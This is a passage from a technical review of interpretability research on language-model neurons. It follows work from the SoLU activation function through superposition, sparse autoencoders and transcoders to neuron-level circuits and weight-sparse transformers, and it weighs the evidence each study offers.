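| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs describe early neurons fairly well and late ones poorly. The method scales well, covering all 18,432 neurons in about 48 hours on one graphics card. But it is a poor measure of whether a neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responded to every phrase about music, and to nothing else, would score badly because no short list of tokens captures music. The method also uses only a neuron's top texts and ignores any activation below half the maximum, so it shares the human test's main weakness.

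The graphs are more useful for finding individual cases. One neuron's graph splits into three unrelated parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". The neuron is clearly polysemantic even in its strongest activations, which the model's activation function was meant to prevent. Another neuron seems to fire on all kinds of tokens when they are part of a repeated sequence. The program also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graph, including an identical pair in layers 1 and 4. Foote and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that superposition might spread a feature over several neurons, or that dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, might lead the model to keep a spare copy.

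Foote and colleagues ran all their Neuron to Graph experiments on one SoLU model, which they chose to keep polysemanticity low. They write that the method also applies to models with ordinary activation functions, though it might describe their neurons less fully. They did not test this, so how much worse it would do on those models is unknown. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, overstates the limitation when it criticises the method because it "works only for the uncommon SoLU Transformer models".

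A newer measure, from *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), does take weak activations into account. The paper uses data in which every input belongs to one of 50 equally common clusters. It squares a neuron's activations, averages them within each cluster, and computes the share of the total that comes from the neuron's main cluster. A neuron that treats all clusters alike scores 2%, and the paper reports how many specialised neurons score above 50%. It compares ReLU, GELU and two newer activation functions, but does not include SoLU.

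This measure would not settle the worry about SoLU either. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 on its main cluster and at 0.1 on each of the other 49. After squaring, the other clusters add up to only 0.49, so the neuron scores 67% even though it responds to all 50 clusters. Real text also doesn't come sorted into clusters.

Nanda's third question, which still has no good answer, was whether solu-1l passes features through the LayerNorm by spreading them thinly over many neurons. Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence of this in their hackathon project. In perhaps their most direct test, they looked for tokens where removing the MLP activations hurt the prediction but no single neuron stood out, and checked whether the LayerNorm enlarged the activations there more than elsewhere. They found no difference, but they compared the activations' mean values before and after the LayerNorm.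 A LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so if they used plain averages, the comparison could not have shown how much the LayerNorm enlarged the activations.

### Joining SoLU and GELU models together

Nanda also asked how the models in each matched pair differ, and guessed that their neurons would be "just totally different". In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the models' residual streams instead of their neurons, using Nanda's three-layer and four-layer models.

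Brown and colleagues used model stitching, which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers. They trained a linear map to connect the two and left everything else unchanged. If both models represent text in similar ways, the combined model should still predict well. They tried connecting the models after different layers and measured the loss on text from the Pile, which Nanda had not used to train these models.

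At every layer and both depths, feeding a SoLU model into a GELU model did more damage than feeding a GELU model into a SoLU model. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent, so the GELU models' activations may hold strictly more useful information. If so, SoLU would have a drawback that ordinary performance tests don't detect.

Another explanation is that GELU models' later layers are harder to connect to anything. Brown and colleagues also joined each model to itself, which worked better for SoLU models than for GELU models. They take this as a sign that SoLU models are easier to stitch. But they point out that ease of stitching can't explain everything, because joining two different models always did more damage than joining a GELU model to itself. That is good evidence that SoLU and GELU models represent text differently, but much weaker evidence that the GELU models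 represent more, especially with only one pair of models at each depth. Brown and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for much larger models.

### The GELU model as a test bed

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, including Nanda, presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder at NeurIPS 2024 in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested it on the neuron activations of gelu-1l, one of the GELU models in the collection, because it was the closest match to the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues had studied. They also tested it on two much larger models.

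They gave the standard autoencoders 50% more features because the new design takes more compute to train. On gelu-1l, the new design still reconstructed the activations more accurately for any given number of active features. It also removed a bias that made the standard design's reconstructions too small. They used only the larger models to test whether people could interpret the features, so the work does not show whether gelu-1l's features are easier to understand than solu-1l's neurons.

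### Availability in 2026

The models are still online. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for solu-1l (*SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code*) showed 23,007 downloads in the previous month. One person or an automated test can download a model many times, so this count is a poor measure of how many researchers use it.

According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the developers deprecated HookedTransformer, the part of the library that loads these models, in version 3.0. It still works in all 3.x versions, but they plan to remove it in the next major version. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* lists an adapter in its replacement for "Neel's SOLU models (old style)" but no separate one for his newer SoLU models, so it is unclear whether solu-1l will load as easily after HookedTransformer is removed.

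Neuroscope has aged more. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, credit it as the main inspiration for their own neuron browser but note that it doesn't cover newer models. Many of these use gated activation functions, which multiply two inputs for each neuron. Either input can be positive or negative, so Gerstner and Schütze show separate examples for all four combinations of signs. In one neuron, the strongest positive activations had no obvious pattern. When both inputs were negative, which happened about 17% of the time, the neuron's largest activations were closely tied to the word "again". A list of its strongest activations overall would not have shown this.

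## From single neurons to other units of analysis

The SoLU paper described two ways to deal with superposition: train models to have less of it, or train them as usual and find the features afterwards. SoLU was an attempt at the first. Over the next few years, much of the field, including Nanda, worked on the second. More recently, some researchers have returned to the first, using far stricter constraints that require far more compute.

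### Superposition in toy models

When the SoLU paper came out, the evidence for superposition was still circumstantial. Less than three months later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it directly in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks and artificial data whose features they had chosen. Nanda is not an author of that paper, but Elhage, Hume, Olsson and Olah are, and all four had worked with him on SoLU.

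In one experiment, a network has to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five, with a ReLU at the end to filter out noise. When the features are common, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

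The pentagon's geometry shows how features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the rest are 144 degrees apart. Suppose the network reads each feature by measuring how far the two numbers point in its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, it reads as 1, its two neighbours read as 0.31, and the other two read as −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes the 0.31s as well. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads as 0.62.

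Such collisions hardly matter when the features are rare, as in Nanda's example of two features sharing one direction. The network then gains three extra features with very little downside.

Elhage and colleagues also found that a small network could compute the absolute values of features while the features were in superposition. They showed that superposition occurs, at least in simple ReLU networks, but thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

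In his glossary, Nanda separates superposition used for storage from superposition used for computation. Storage happens in the residual stream and other places that hold information between steps. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 possible tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so some sharing of dimensions is almost unavoidable. Computation happens in the neurons, when an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons. Nanda expected this kind to be messier, because a change in one feature affects how the activation function treats every other feature on the same neuron. He had no idea whether it is actually harder for models.

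This distinction limits what SoLU could have achieved. SoLU changes only the neurons, so even a perfect version would have left superposition in the residual stream. The distinction also limits what we can infer about SoLU from the toy models, since most of them deal with storage.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried the second route on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They left the model as it was and trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features, which it chooses from a long list of learned ones. It works in two steps:

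f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token, and f is the list of feature activations, most of which should be zero. Each d is a feature's direction in the space of neurons, with a length of 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the directions, the weights W and the constants b and c by minimising this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

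The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

SoLU shrinks the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size because the pattern is spread over four neurons. An autoencoder can instead give the pattern its own direction, (½, ½, ½, ½), and describe it with one feature at strength 2. Using a separate feature for each neuron would take a total activation of 4, so the penalty favours the single feature. The model can therefore keep spreading its features over many neurons, and the researcher can still read them one at a time.

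### What it found that the neurons had hidden

Bricken and colleagues focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Anyone studying the neurons would probably have missed this feature, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 texts, and only in one of them.

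They also found a feature for base64, the encoding that the SoLU paper's clearest neuron responded to. No neuron in this model matched the feature. The closest one had a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also fired on code, HTML and parts of web addresses. In a second model, trained from a different random start, the autoencoder found a base64 feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.85 with the first. This is good evidence that these models reliably learn the feature, however they represent it across their neurons.

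For a broader comparison, one author scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, to avoid a weakness of the team's earlier tests, which had concentrated on the strongest ones. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used explanations of features and neurons to predict which tokens they made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

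This is a better test than the one in the SoLU paper, although it relied on a single human judge. But the neurons came from an ordinary ReLU model, so it doesn't show how autoencoder features compare with SoLU neurons. Weak activations were also still a problem. When the Arabic feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98% when it was strongly active. The team acknowledged that some polysemanticity might remain at low activations.

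The features were also incomplete. When the team replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from its MLP layer. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Larger autoencoders also split features, much as larger SoLU models had split neurons. The single base64 feature in an autoencoder with 512 features became three in one with 4,096. There may be no single correct list of features for a model, which makes it hard to tell when a researcher has found them all.

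### Why Anthropic gave up on changing the architecture

Bricken and colleagues had first spent significant time trying to train models without superposition. They expected such models to perform worse but still be very useful for research. They gave up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time.

They blame the loss function for polysemantic neurons. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which depends on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. In their example of one neuron and four features, this loss is lower when the neuron fires on two features instead of one. With squared error, both arrangements have an average loss of 0.5, so training would not favour the polysemantic one. Sparse autoencoders are trained with squared error, so the team thought these models could avoid the problem.

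The argument gives convincing reason to doubt that a language model could ever be fully monosemantic. But it doesn't rule out large improvements, and a model with many more neurons than this example would have less need to combine features.

### How Nanda's view moved

Nanda already had doubts about neurons before these results. He wrote in his glossary that the idea of one feature per neuron seemed "at best only slightly true for transformers". In his 2023 interview on AXRP, he called superposition a "core problem" and said researchers were much better at understanding attention heads than neurons. He thought it plausible that some of a model's computation aligns with its neurons and some doesn't, and that the two differ little except that the unaligned part is much harder to interpret.

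At that time Nanda was still proposing projects on SoLU neurons. He later added a note to the top of his list of open problems on superposition, saying that sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems mattered. By then he was working on sparse autoencoders himself at Google DeepMind, which he joined in 2023.

In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published a paper on transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates an entire MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, using a wide hidden layer in which few features are active at once. This helps with the obstacle that led to SoLU, the non-linear step in the middle of the MLP layer. A researcher can see which inputs activate a feature, and what the feature adds to the residual stream, without interpreting any neurons.

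Later researchers extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. Barez and colleagues explain that replacing a model's MLP layers with these, while holding its attention patterns and normalisation fixed, makes the rest of the computation approximately linear. Researchers can then trace a feature's activation back to a sum of contributions from earlier features. But the tracing can be wrong if an experiment changes the normalisation a lot, and training the transcoders takes a lot of computing. A set for Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized Google model, took about 3,844 hours on high-end graphics cards.

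### The limits of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind became much less optimistic about sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much older method that takes little compute and uses labelled examples to find one direction in the model's activations that separates the two classes. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

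In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), another paper Nanda co-authored, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. The autoencoders at first seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that apparent improvements repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

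These are fair tests of whether autoencoders help detect something a researcher can already name and label. They provide much less evidence about how well autoencoders find features nobody has thought to look for, which was the original purpose. Barez and colleagues still prefer autoencoders for finding such features.

A more serious problem is that autoencoders may not find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. So an accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's own features. But Bricken and colleagues had other evidence. When their Arabic feature fired, it made Arabic tokens more likely, even though the autoencoder had not been trained on the model's output.

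### The case for still studying neurons

Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work unfairly compared autoencoder features with the output of an MLP layer, after the second linear map, where there is no reason to expect individual dimensions to be interpretable. They instead used the neuron activations, before that map.

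They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from Meta, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose between "have" and "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and froze the others at their average values. If they had found the right neurons, the model should still choose correctly, and it should lose this ability when only the top neurons were frozen. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is roughly the number of autoencoder features needed. Using neurons also avoids the error that an autoencoder always leaves, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

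This is strong evidence that neurons are useful for locating a computation, even in a model that wasn't trained to have interpretable neurons. It isn't evidence that the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron could be essential for choosing "have" over "has" and still do something unrelated on other text.

Llama's neurons also need a different reading from the ones in the SoLU paper, because they use a gated activation function. Gerstner and Schütze, whose browser GLUScope covers this kind of neuron, give the formula for SwiGLU, a common version:

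activation = Swish(gate) × in

Each neuron has two sets of input weights, which produce "gate" and "in". Its activation is Swish(gate) multiplied by "in". Swish is a smooth function much like GELU and never falls below about −0.28. If both inputs are 3, the activation is about 8.6, but if both are −3, it is only about 0.4. This is why a list of the strongest examples would have missed the pattern in the "again" neuron, which showed only when both inputs were negative.

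Far more often, about 68% of the time, that neuron's gate was positive and its other input negative, which made the activation negative. The strongest negative activations came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". This is one neuron chosen as an illustration, but it shows that small activations can be the informative ones even without a LayerNorm to enlarge them.

### Training for interpretability again

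In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the idea of training models to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they constrained the connections between neurons instead of the activation function. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only about one activation in four. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard to spread a concept widely.

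They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance. The part for closing quotations has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

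The team also used its understanding to predict mistakes. One model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the earlier text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that mistake. A successful prediction is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label for the 20 texts that activate a neuron most. But the team worked through only three tasks by hand, and chose them because they looked simple.

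Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. SoLU, by comparison, slowed training by less than 1%. Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce a leading model, but they hope to build a series of interpretable models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, whose mechanisms might also appear in larger models. So far they have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

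Other researchers have since moved from neurons to a smaller unit, the individual weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined.

The survey by Barez and colleagues uses SoLU to explain why such broad constraints might be necessary. It describes SoLU as a local constraint that may not have removed the network's incentive to compress features, and says this motivates constraints on the whole network, such as sparse weights. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a LayerNorm can enlarge a small activation but can't restore a connection whose weight is zero. It is less convincing as an explanation of where the newer work came from, because Gao and colleagues mention SoLU only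 briefly, in their review of related research.

Constraining the whole network hasn't eliminated polysemanticity either. Gao and colleagues found that some components with a clear role in a task also did other things elsewhere, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may always be worthwhile, or that their models, with thousands of neurons per layer, are still too narrow. The loss function may also be partly responsible, since these models are trained with cross-entropy too.
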